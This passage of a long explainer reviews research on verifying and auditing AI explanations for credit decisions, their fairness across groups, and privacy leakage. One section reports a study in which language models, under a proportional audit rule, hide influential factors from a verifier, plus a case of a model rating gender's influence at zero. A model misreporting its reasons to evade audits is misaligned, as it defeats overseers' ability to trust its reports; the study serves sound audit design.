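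Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner can check little more than whether an explanation is consistent with the model, because there is no single correct explanation. This goes a bit too far, since an auditor can test an attribution once the bank has named its reference profile. The bank's freedom lies mainly in choosing which question to answer, and it would have much less freedom if it had to fix its method, settings and reference profile before seeing any applications.

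They also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but even when a model passes such a test, the letters explaining its decisions can be false. An applicant with a legal right to an explanation needs someone to check the one she receives.

### Proving that an explanation came from the model

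A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that convinces a checker that someone carried out a computation correctly on secret numbers, without revealing the numbers. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that produces such proofs for LIME. With a bank and an applicant, it would work like this:

1. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short string computed from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the bank can't swap in other weights that match it. The bank commits to a secret random number in the same way. It also publishes the model's general design and either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
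2. The applicant sends her data and a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate the variants of her application that LIME needs. Neither side can steer which variants come up.
4. The bank runs the model on the variants, fits LIME's linear formula and sends her the decision, the features with the largest weights and a proof.
5. Her software checks the proof against the published commitments.

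If the check succeeds, the applicant knows that the committed model made the decision and that LIME, run as stated on the same model, produced the explanation, because a false proof has only a negligible chance of passing. Le Merrer and Trédan's impossibility result depends on a single applicant lacking this kind of evidence. She doesn't need to collect other people's letters, so the sample-size limits on auditing with random inputs don't apply.

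Proving every step of LIME's fitting would be slow, so ExpProof proves only that the result is close to the best possible fit. The fitting problem has a companion, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a value below which no formula's error can fall. (The error here includes LIME's penalty on large weights.) Suppose the bank's formula has an error of 0.412 and its dual solution gives a lower limit of 0.410. The formula is then within 0.002 of the best one, even if nobody knows what the best one is. In symbols, if $w$ is the bank's formula, $w^*$ the best one, $\ell$ the error and $g(v)$ the limit from a dual solution $v$, the proof establishes that

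$$\ell(w) - \ell(w^*) \leq \ell(w) - g(v) \leq \varepsilon$$

for an agreed tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three data sets, two of them about credit, using a server with 64 processors. They also tested BorderLIME, a variant of LIME. If an applicant is far from the approval threshold, the model may reject every altered version of her application, which leaves LIME with no difference in outcomes to explain. BorderLIME searches in several directions for a nearby input with the opposite outcome and explains the model's behavior around that input.

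| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

Even the slowest of these would be fast enough for a bank that takes a day to send a letter, and the applicant's phone could probably do the checking. But the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, with fewer than 1,000 weights in total, and the forests had five or six trees. The times are also for 300 variants per explanation. Explanations fitted the model better with 5,000, but proofs for that many would take longer because each proof has to cover the model's output on every variant. Rounding the networks'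 weights so that the proof software could handle them reduced accuracy by about 1%.

A valid proof doesn't make an explanation faithful. If a lender had attached proofs to the LIME explanations that did badly on credit data in Carmichael and Scheirer's benchmark, every proof would still have passed. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this, listing verifiability as only one condition for trusting an explanation, alongside faithfulness, stability and resistance to manipulation. A provider could in principle prove how well LIME's formula fits the model near the applicant, since zero-knowledge proofs can also cover that kind of calculation. A proof of the explanation doesn't cover how the provider trained the model, which would take a separate proof.

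Similar techniques can verify other claims about a secret model. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proves that a model is fair without using any explanation, which is close to what Bordt and colleagues recommend. Clients keep commitments to their queries, so the provider can't alter the record before the audit. Two other papers verify claims about how training data affected a model. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify scores for how much each training example was worth, which are related to Shapley values. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025), a third party with little computing power checks a developer's claims by retraining the model several times. The number of retrainings doesn't grow with the size of the data set, and the guarantee holds even if the developer cheats and has unlimited computing power.

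### Spot checks that don't reward silence

An auditor who can query the model but lacks the resources to test every stated reason must choose which to test. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an obvious way of choosing encourages the explainer to leave things out.

They describe a game between a verifier and a language model. The model answers a question and then rates how much each factor in the input influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. The verifier picks some of the factors, replaces each one a few times and counts how often the answer changes. The penalty for a checked factor is the squared gap between the model's rating and that measured frequency. If $p_j$ is the rating for factor $j$, $\Delta_j$ the true chance that replacing it changes the answer, $\hat{D}_j$ the measured frequency and $n$ the number of replacements,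 the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_j - \hat{D}_j)^2\bigr] = (p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The second term comes from random variation in the measurement, so changing the rating can't reduce it. If the rating also doesn't affect whether the verifier checks the factor, the model does best by giving a truthful rating, which makes the first term zero.

Problems arise when the verifier concentrates on the factors that the model rates as important, though this seems sensible when it can make only a few checks. A high rating then makes a check more likely, and even a truthful rating usually brings some penalty when checked. If the verifier checks factors in proportion to their ratings, it never checks a factor rated zero.

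Suppose replacing an applicant's income always changes the decision and replacing her postcode changes it half the time. The truthful ratings are then 1 for income and 0.5 for postcode. The auditor checks one factor per letter on average, with three replacements. Three replacements can't change the decision exactly half the time, so a truthful rating for postcode always receives a penalty when the auditor checks it, and that penalty averages 0.083. The table compares the truthful report with one that rates income at 1 and postcode at 0.

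| How the auditor chooses what to check | Expected penalty for the truth | Expected penalty for hiding postcode |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 0.028 | 0 |
| At random, ignoring the ratings | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| 10% at random, the rest by rating | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 20% at random, the rest by rating | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The report that hides the postcode gets a perfect score when the checks are purely proportional, but when they are purely random, its penalty is four times that of a truthful report.

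As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues recommend that the auditor choose a small share of the checks, such as 10%, at random. They prove that above some threshold share, which depends on the factors' true effects, truthful ratings do better than rating every factor at zero. The proof doesn't rule out partial distortions. In the postcode example, 10% is too little to prevent one, but 20% makes hiding the postcode worse than telling the truth. Even at 20%, the best rating for postcode is about 0.45, slightly below its true influence. Exact truth is the best policy only if all the checks are random.

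To test the theory, they calculated the best possible reports for 4,000 cases, using effects measured on five language models and four sets of questions. With proportional checks, the best reports hid 36.9% of all factors and rated the other 63.1% truthfully. The second figure makes the rule look better than it is, because a report of all zeros can never lose anything under this rule, so the truthful ratings were probably for factors that had no effect. Adding a bonus for each checked factor that the model had reported produced the opposite distortion, giving factors with no effect ratings of around 0.39. Purely random checks made every best rating truthful. In a sample of 600 cases, choosing 10% of the checks at random made about 98% of the best ratings truthful under three different penalty formulas.

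The evidence from real language models is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues listed several possible reports with the expected reward for each, the models almost always chose to hide everything under proportional checks and to tell the truth under random ones. But the researchers had told the models to pick the highest reward shown, so this mostly tests whether the models can find the largest number in a list. When the models saw only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, proportional checks did lead to more hiding, but the researchers take this as evidence of the effect's direction, not as proof that the models had worked out the best strategy.

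A model can also misreport its reasons without any strategy. In one case, researchers told a language model that an interviewer had given Helen and John difficult maths questions, and that Helen did badly and John did well. Asked who was good at maths, the model answered "John" and rated the influence of gender at zero, but its answer changed when the researchers changed the genders. That doesn't prove bias, because the change may also have swapped which candidate did well. The case still illustrates the danger of proportional checks, which would never have tested gender because the model rated it at zero.

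Likewise, a regulator that tests only the reasons a bank gives in its credit letters will never test a postcode that the bank leaves out. Random checks avoid this, but they work as an incentive only if a wrong report leads to a penalty for the bank. The verifier also replaces one factor at a time, so in the earlier example, where the bankruptcy and the court judgment were each enough for refusal, it would measure no effect for either.

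### Confidential access for a regulator

A regulator can examine a secret model without the public seeing it, and the EU's Court of Justice already requires companies that claim trade secrets to show the material to an authority or court. Under *Article 74* of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can get a high-risk system's source code through a reasoned request if they need it to assess whether the system meets the act's technical requirements. They must first have exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient, and they must keep what they obtain confidential. According to a summary in the European Commission's *Article 74*, authorities can exercise their powers remotely. In the text reproduced by Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke (2024) in *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, the authority for banks is normally the national financial supervisor.

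This power may not cover every explanation, because the technical requirements include Article 13 but not the individual right in Article 86. A supervisor could therefore get the code of a scoring model with a built-in explanation tool more easily than the code of a tool the bank added later. The technical requirements also don't apply to credit scoring yet.

US regulators have examined lenders' models. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reported on examinations of institutions that use credit scoring models. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) notes that the report also covered how lenders derive the reasons in their notices from machine learning models.

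A regulator with full access can rerun the explanation software, try other settings and test the model directly. Bordt and colleagues warn that doing this properly for a system built by a large team takes a lot of staff and money. They also doubt that an examiner could show a bank chose the wrong settings when several are reasonable. The examiner can reduce that problem by testing whether the explanations predict the model's behaviour rather than whether the settings are best.

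Afroogh and colleagues instead want qualified experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify its performance without explaining how it works. A bank could use such a certificate to judge whether its model predicts defaults well, but a refused applicant still wouldn't know which of her data counted against her.

### Using a model simple enough to read

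Someone who can read a model doesn't need a separate explanation of it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that important decisions should, wherever possible, use models that people can read. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand.

Like Afroogh and colleagues, Rudin argues that no explanation can match a complicated model completely. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, Rudin adds, nobody can trust it, because nobody knows which 10% is wrong. This is true for an applicant who has only her letter, but an auditor who can query the model can find out where the explanation is wrong.

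Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin compares it with a model that fits in a sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. A program called CORELS found these rules in under a minute by minimising

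$$\text{share of people misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, for instance, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Having more factors reduces readability and gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, Rudin calculates that more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, about 73% of surveys would contain at least one.

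COMPAS also shows how an explanation can go wrong. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. According to Rudin, COMPAS might not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, so the formula could have matched the scores well while using a factor that COMPAS ignores. Anyone with the real formula could have settled the question by reading it. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so the obstacle here is secrecy rather than complexity.

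Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models have to be complicated, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while being able to read the models led to larger gains by exposing problems in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that many models are often about equally good at the same task, so a developer can look for a readable one among them. This is a good reason to look, though some tasks may have no readable model that performs as well.

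Readable models can take more expertise and computation to build, and a company that charges for each prediction would lose income if anyone could do the calculation for free. Rudin rejects the common objection that people would game a published model, because if a score measures creditworthiness well, people should have to become more creditworthy to raise it.

Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box for certain important decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require providers of black boxes to report how accurate readable alternatives are. It seems easier to enforce because it requires a measurement, not proof that no better readable model exists, and it would fit easily on a disclosure list.

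*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) supports readable models for tables of data but doubts that they can match neural networks on images and sound. It also points out that organisations can't easily replace their existing systems, and cites a study of two public policy areas in which readable models were not necessarily easier to explain.

Others defend approximate explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists used an AI system to find lung lesions. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the system. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues for testing and improving such methods instead of abandoning them, much as science manages the biases of human experts. These arguments are reasonable for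 a hospital where the developer and the doctors both want the right diagnosis, but they don't help an applicant whose bank doesn't want her to challenge its decision.

Even with a published, readable model such as the bank's linear score, the main reason for a refusal can depend on which reference profile the bank chooses. But the applicant doesn't have to rely on that choice, because she can put her own figures into the published formula and see what would get her approved.

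### What each remedy costs and establishes

| Remedy | Main cost | What stays secret | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes of computing per letter, for small models | The weights, apart from what the decision and explanation reveal | The stated method and the committed model produced this explanation |
| Random spot checks | A few queries per checked factor, and penalties for wrong reports | The weights, apart from what the answers to queries reveal | How closely the stated influences match measured ones |
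| Regulator's access | Skilled staff, computing power and time | The model, from everyone except the regulator | Whatever the regulator's tests can measure, though the public has to trust the result |
| Published readable model | Effort to build it, and lost income from licensing | Nothing about the model | How the model reached every decision |

A regulator that tests a bank's model in March can't be sure the bank still uses it in June. If the bank has published a commitment to the model and attaches a proof to each letter, both the regulator and the applicant can check whether it is still in use. The proofs can't establish whether LIME suits the model, but the regulator can measure that with random spot checks. For credit decisions based on a few dozen figures, though, a lender should probably find out how accurate a readable model would be before paying for any of this.

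## Comparisons between groups of people: are explanations fair?

Fair explanations must be equally faithful for different groups and must not hide discrimination by the model. An auditor has to check these separately, because a bank's explanations might be wrong equally often for long-term residents and recent immigrants but still hide the model's use of immigrant status every time.

### Measuring a gap between groups

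Studies of this problem often measure faithfulness as fidelity, the share of people for whom a simple imitation of the model gives the same decision as the model. Suppose a bank explains its model with a short formula, and the two agree for 95 of 100 residents and 80 of 100 immigrants. They disagree for 5 residents and 20 immigrants, a fourfold difference that is easy to miss if only the average of 87.5% is reported. With the same rates in a sample of 900 residents and 100 immigrants, the average would be 93.5% and the difference would be even easier to miss.

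The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose the model approves 65 residents and 50 immigrants, and the formula's only errors are approving people the model refused. The formula then approves 70 people in each group. Anyone who judged the bank by its explanations would think it treated the groups equally, although the model's approval rates differ by 15 percentage points.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved the general relationship. Let $B$ be the model's decision and $E$ the imitation's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let "gap" mean the immigrants' approval rate minus the residents'. Then

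$$\text{gap}_E - \text{gap}_B = \text{mean}_{\text{immigrants}}(E - B) - \text{mean}_{\text{residents}}(E - B)$$

In the example, both sides equal 0.15. If the errors in each group cancelled out, the formula would give the correct approval rates but still be wrong about individual people.

### What the early studies found

Balagopalan and colleagues measured these gaps on four data sets. They trained a logistic regression (a model based on a weighted sum) and a neural network on each data set. They then explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple model that imitate the original model as a whole. The table gives LIME's results in percentage points.

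| What the model predicts | Groups | Gap between groups, logistic regression | Gap between groups, neural network | Worst group below average, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in US census data | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race, five groups | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race, two groups | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

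The gaps are large for two of the neural networks and small everywhere else. The paper's headline figure of up to 7% is lower because it is based on a different measure, of how well the imitation ranks people.

In the census results, the two groups differ by 20.6 points, but the worse-served group is only 6.9 points below the average. This can happen if that group makes up about two thirds of the data, which in this data set means men. An auditor should therefore test every group and not assume that the smaller or poorer one gets the worse explanations.

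SHAP's contributions add up to the model's output by design, even if individual contributions are wrong, so SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every feature. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted it to fewer features, as a bank does when it gives only a few reasons.

SHAP did much worse in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), which tested six attribution methods on data about credit, school performance and reoffending. One test keeps the five features that the explanation ranks highest unchanged, adds a little noise to the rest and records how much the model's predicted probability changes. If the explanation found the right features, the probability should barely change. The result differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons.

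Across all of Dai and colleagues' measures, 30 of 162 comparisons showed a significant difference, compared with about eight expected by chance. Significant differences appeared in 33% of the comparisons for integrated gradients, 30% for SHAP and 11% for LIME. Eleven of the 30 concerned only the number of features in the explanations, which Dai and colleagues don't consider unfair in itself, because a model may really use more features for one group. Each comparison also used only five averages per group, so the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

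### Attempts to close the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues tried several ways to narrow the gaps. They refitted LIME's formulas with extra weight on the examples they had got wrong, which narrowed the gaps for the neural networks on three data sets but not on the reoffending data. They also trained an explanatory decision tree on equal numbers of people from each group. This made little difference in most cases and widened the gap in one.

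Making the model itself fairer helped more, at least by one measure. On the bar exam data, the tree's gap in matching decisions fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its gap in ranking people rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. A provider that published only the gap in matching decisions could make the repair look like a complete success.

The causes of these gaps are only partly clear. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) found that LIME's gaps grew when members of the disadvantaged group in the test data had little in common with those in the training data. Its simulations and census data gave opposite results on whether it helps to leave the protected trait, such as sex or race, out of the model.

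### Newer evidence from language models

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended this work to text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, using six attribution methods and five language models. Some of their data were sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". Of 5,040 comparisons between male and female inputs, 72.4% showed a significant difference in explanation quality. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual threshold for a small effect.

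These figures are much higher than the 18.5% from Dai and colleagues, partly because the task in two of the four data sets was to identify the gender in the sentence. The differences were less frequent when gender mattered less to the task.

Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the balanced sentence pairs. The differences remained, so the researchers concluded that the explanation methods contribute to the problem. That doesn't quite follow, because a model can treat the genders differently even when its training data are balanced. It could label every sentence correctly by detecting male words and labelling everything else female. Deleting "he" would then change the label and deleting "she" would not, so even a perfect explanation method would get different scores for the two sentences. The results fit this possibility, since different methods often favoured the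 same gender when applied to the same model.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the explanations that language models write for their own answers, which can leave out a stereotype that influenced the answer. It reports differences in explanation quality between demographic groups, but treats its measure of faithfulness as a rough indicator of differences rather than a direct measurement.

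Explanations can be equally faithful for two groups but more useful to one of them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that all groups should be equally able to understand explanations and act on them, and that equal attributions don't guarantee this. For example, a bank could correctly tell refused residents that they need to earn £2,000 more and refused immigrants that they need to earn £12,000 more. Each explanation would be accurate, so an auditor would notice the difference only by comparing the required changes between groups.

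### Why a low attribution doesn't clear the model

A model can make favourable predictions much less often for one racial group than for another even when race has an attribution close to zero, so a bank can't rely on a low attribution for race or sex to show that its model is fair. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bias in neural networks, reports an example in a network trained on the census data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet the rate of favourable predictions in one racial group was 56% of the rate in the other. The tool trained this network itself, so the figures don't describe a model used for real decisions.

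The bank's linear score (income plus three times the years of credit history, with a pass mark of 56) can produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 residents each have six years of history and 100 recent immigrants each have two, and in both groups half the people earn 40 and half earn 50. All the residents pass, with 58 or 68. The immigrants who earn 50 just pass with 56, but those who earn 40 score 46 and fail. The bank therefore approves 100% of residents and 50% of immigrants, even though the score doesn't use immigrant status. Immigrant status can get a SHAP contribution of exactly zero, like the unused postcode earlier.

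Here, credit history acts as a proxy for immigrant status. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as a part of the model that influences the output and is statistically associated with the protected trait. Removing the trait from the model, an approach called "fairness through unawareness", isn't enough because proxies can remain.

Now suppose the bank adds 12 points to every recent immigrant's score to make up for the short history. Everyone passes, so the approval rates are equal, but immigrant status now has a high attribution. A low attribution for the protected trait is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for equal outcomes, as Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*.

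Attributions can still help if the auditor looks at every feature. In the original score, credit history contributes −12 for every immigrant and nothing for any resident, relative to a reference profile with six years of history. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes a fairness test that is likewise based on how all the features relate to the protected trait.

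Retraining complicates such an audit because it can change which features look important. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends training several versions of the model and combining their attributions. The combined attributions are good for judging the bank's training procedure, but not the particular version that refused an applicant.

### Two direct tests for discrimination

An auditor can also look for discrimination without using explanations, either by changing only the protected trait on each application and counting how many decisions change, or by comparing outcome rates between groups. These tests give opposite results on the two versions of the bank's score.

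| Test | Original score | Score with 12 extra points for immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change when only immigrant status changes | 0 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Approval rate for residents and immigrants | 100% and 50% | 100% and 100% |

The tests roughly match two ideas in US law that *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) describes. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a protected trait to treat people differently, while disparate impact means that other features act as proxies for the trait and put a group at a disadvantage. A common threshold for disparate impact is a rate for the disadvantaged group below 80% of the other group's. The original score falls below this threshold, at 50%. Since July 2026, however, Regulation B no longer supports challenges to lenders based on disparate impact alone.

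Changing only the trait misses proxies, because the immigrant's credit history stays at two years. Each result also applies only to the application tested. *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* (2020) warns that a model may barely react to the trait on one application and react strongly on a slightly different one. Deck and colleagues also raise a philosophical objection from earlier work. If features that look like effects of a person's sex are part of what sex means in society, it is unclear what "the same person with a different sex" would be.

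Comparing outcome rates between groups catches proxies but doesn't explain why the rates differ. If immigrants had lower incomes, a bank that treated applicants with the same finances equally would still approve a smaller share of immigrants. Equal rates can also mislead, since a bank could achieve them by approving immigrants at random, including people unlikely to repay. Comparing only applicants who would repay avoids this problem, but a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

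The two tests therefore work best together, and an explanation method can then help find the source of a gap. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe one such method, which shuffles a feature's values among all applicants and records how much the gap between groups shrinks. In the bank's original score, shuffling credit history would bring both approval rates to about 75% and close the gap. Shuffling income would leave the gap at 50 points. The auditor would then know that credit history causes the gap, but would still have to decide whether the bank is justified in using it.

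### Do explanations help people to find discrimination?

The US requires credit notices partly in the hope that lenders will discriminate less if they have to give reasons. Explanations have sometimes exposed problems, such as the law school network's dependence on race. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study that applied LIME to models predicting whether young offenders would offend again. The models relied largely on static variables where these were available, which the survey treats as a sign that they were learning to be biased. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 160 people, which found that different styles of explanation may be better at exposing different problems, such as unfairness across a whole model or in a single case.

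The general claim that explanations make AI fairer has weaker support. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types, including claims that explanations help people to report unfairness, trace its sources or reduce it. They found that the claims were often vague, based on no clear idea of what fairness required, or beyond what the methods could do. Many articles didn't specify the kind of fairness or who would benefit.

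Such claims remain common. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), another survey, still lists as a benefit that uncovering bias can "ensure" fair decisions, but someone also has to fix the bias. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that deal with explainability also mention fairness. This suggests that people often link the two, but it doesn't show that one leads to the other.

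Accurate information can distract people from discrimination. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model that predicted black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Some participants saw little beyond the candidate's profile and the prediction. Others also saw accurate but unhelpful material, such as the model's accuracy and charts of the candidate's grades. Those who saw the most agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. Concerns about race or gender were most common among those who saw the least (12 of 28 people). None of the 83 participants fully worked out the model's rule. The material didn't include attributions, so the experiment tests the effect of padding an explanation, which a bank could easily do.

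The study by Daish and colleagues seems more encouraging. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. For each participant, they measured the difference between the refusal rates for black and white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average difference was smallest with the chart.

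But participants made more decisions in the later conditions listed here, and random differences shrink as the number of decisions grows. The table's last column gives the average difference for someone who decides every case by tossing a coin.

| Condition | Decisions per racial group | Reported difference (points) | Difference from coin tosses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
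| AI recommendations | 8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| Recommendations and bias chart | 16 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions wouldn't distort the results. The close match with coin tosses suggests that the unequal numbers did distort them, so the study provides little evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports the most useful experiment for deciding what to disclose. In it, 350 people judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that gave a favourable prediction for 60% of men and 40% of women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college and so act as a proxy for gender.

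Charts of each feature's contribution helped participants notice the bias when they showed gender, but not when they showed only the university. In both cases, participants who saw the charts accepted fewer women than those who didn't. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's decisions instead of challenging them.

In the university version, participants' decisions became fairer when they had the charts and also learned that the model was biased and that a proxy could be responsible. Without the charts, learning about the bias and which universities were linked to women made participants more aware of the unfairness but didn't make their decisions significantly fairer. A bank that gives its staff explanations of a model's scores should therefore also tell them how approval rates differ between groups and which features are closely linked to protected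 traits.

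## Safety studies: what explanations leak and how they affect users

An explanation for a refused loan gives people more information than the refusal alone, and some of it can help them copy a bank's model or work out private facts about the people in its data. An explanation can also persuade a loan officer to accept a wrong recommendation. Researchers have measured both leakage and misplaced trust, and the results depend heavily on the model, the data and the task.

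### Why explanations leak

When the bank with the linear score refuses an applicant, she learns only that she scored below 56. A gradient explanation would also give her the model's weights for income and credit history, 1 and 3, which are the whole formula apart from the pass mark. A neural network's gradient describes only a small area around one input, so copying the network takes many gradients, but each one still carries far more information than a yes or no.

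Explanations also contain information about the person they concern. Suppose a letter gives an applicant's SHAP contributions as −10 for income and −3 for credit history, relative to a profile with an income of 50 and three years of history. Anyone who has the letter and knows the formula can work out that she earns 40 and has two years of history.

The link between a gradient and the training data is less direct. A model usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones. Training tends to push the boundary between approval and refusal away from those examples, so small changes to one of them barely move the output, and its gradient is small. An unusually small gradient therefore suggests that a person was in the training data. If the bank trained its model only on customers with debt problems, being in that data would itself reveal that a person had debt problems.

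*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It found that no type of explanation was unsafe everywhere and no defence worked everywhere. It also argues that researchers should compare an attacker who has the explanations with the same attacker who has only the model's outputs, because outputs leak information too. Many of the studies changed other parts of the attack when they added explanations, so their results may overstate what the explanations contributed.

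### Who was in the training data

The first extensive study was *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* by Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019). They gave a simulated attacker a set of records, half of them from the training data, and measured how well it could identify those. With gradient explanations, the attacker did better than chance on models trained on shopping histories and Texas hospital stays, but not on models trained on US census data or records of diabetic patients.

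The models' accuracy suggests why. The Texas model classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones, so it had memorised much of its training data. The census model classified 85% of both correctly. But memorisation alone isn't enough for the attack to work. A model that sorted photographs into 100 classes had an even larger gap, with 97% accuracy on training photographs and 29% on new ones, but its gradients varied so much between pictures that the attack failed. Shokri and colleagues also found no evidence that explanations helped an attacker who already knew the model's error on each record.

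Explanations that consist of influential training examples are riskier, because they contain training records. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost all of a data set from such explanations when the data had many features. They warn that minorities are especially exposed, since unusual records tend to have more influence on a model.

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, report much higher leakage than earlier work. They tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and measured what share of the training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. Random guessing would score 0.1%. They then looked for safer settings for each method or, if it had no settings, altered the explanations themselves. The table gives the scores for four methods, in per cent. (Anchors is a method that looks for conditions sufficient to keep the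 model's output the same.)

| Method | Small photographs, default | Small photographs, protected | Traffic signs, default | Traffic signs, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4.88 | 0.34 | 43.52 | 15.88 |
| SHAP | 5.04 | 0.00 | 28.83 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 10.26 | 0.12 | 21.52 | 0.13 |
| Anchors | 45.44 | 14.16 | 80.80 | 0.00 |

The default scores are close to a worst case. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack 20 times with different random seeds and picked the best run, and their attacker had some of the model's training data. Without that data, LIME's score on the small photographs fell to 4.6%, though SHAP's hardly changed. They also developed the attack using training images from one distribution and other images from another, so some of its success may come from that difference. When both sets came from the same distribution, the scores for seven methods on the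 small photographs were between 0.07% and 0.52%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues describe, ran a study more relevant to credit. They tested whether the distance between a person and her counterfactual reveals that she was in the training data. On data about home equity loans, one method of generating counterfactuals let an attacker identify 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With 10,000 people in each group, that would mean 513 correct identifications and 100 false ones. In several tests on other data, almost nothing leaked.

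A person who was never in the training data can be at risk too. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM in which researchers reconstructed people's private inputs from their Shapley values. Features that had more influence on the model's output were easier to recover. In other experiments, explanations revealed race or sex better than the model's outputs did. Some of this leakage remained through proxies even when the model used neither trait. A US credit notice that gives only "length of credit history" probably leaks much less than a letter full of numbers.

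### Copying the model

ETSI's specification TS 104 224 lists model extraction, or copying a model, as a threat arising from explicability. How much explanations help someone copy a model depends on their type. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues cite, a copy of a small image network needed 10 gradient explanations to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary labels. In another, 1,000 queries with counterfactuals produced a copy of a census income model that agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

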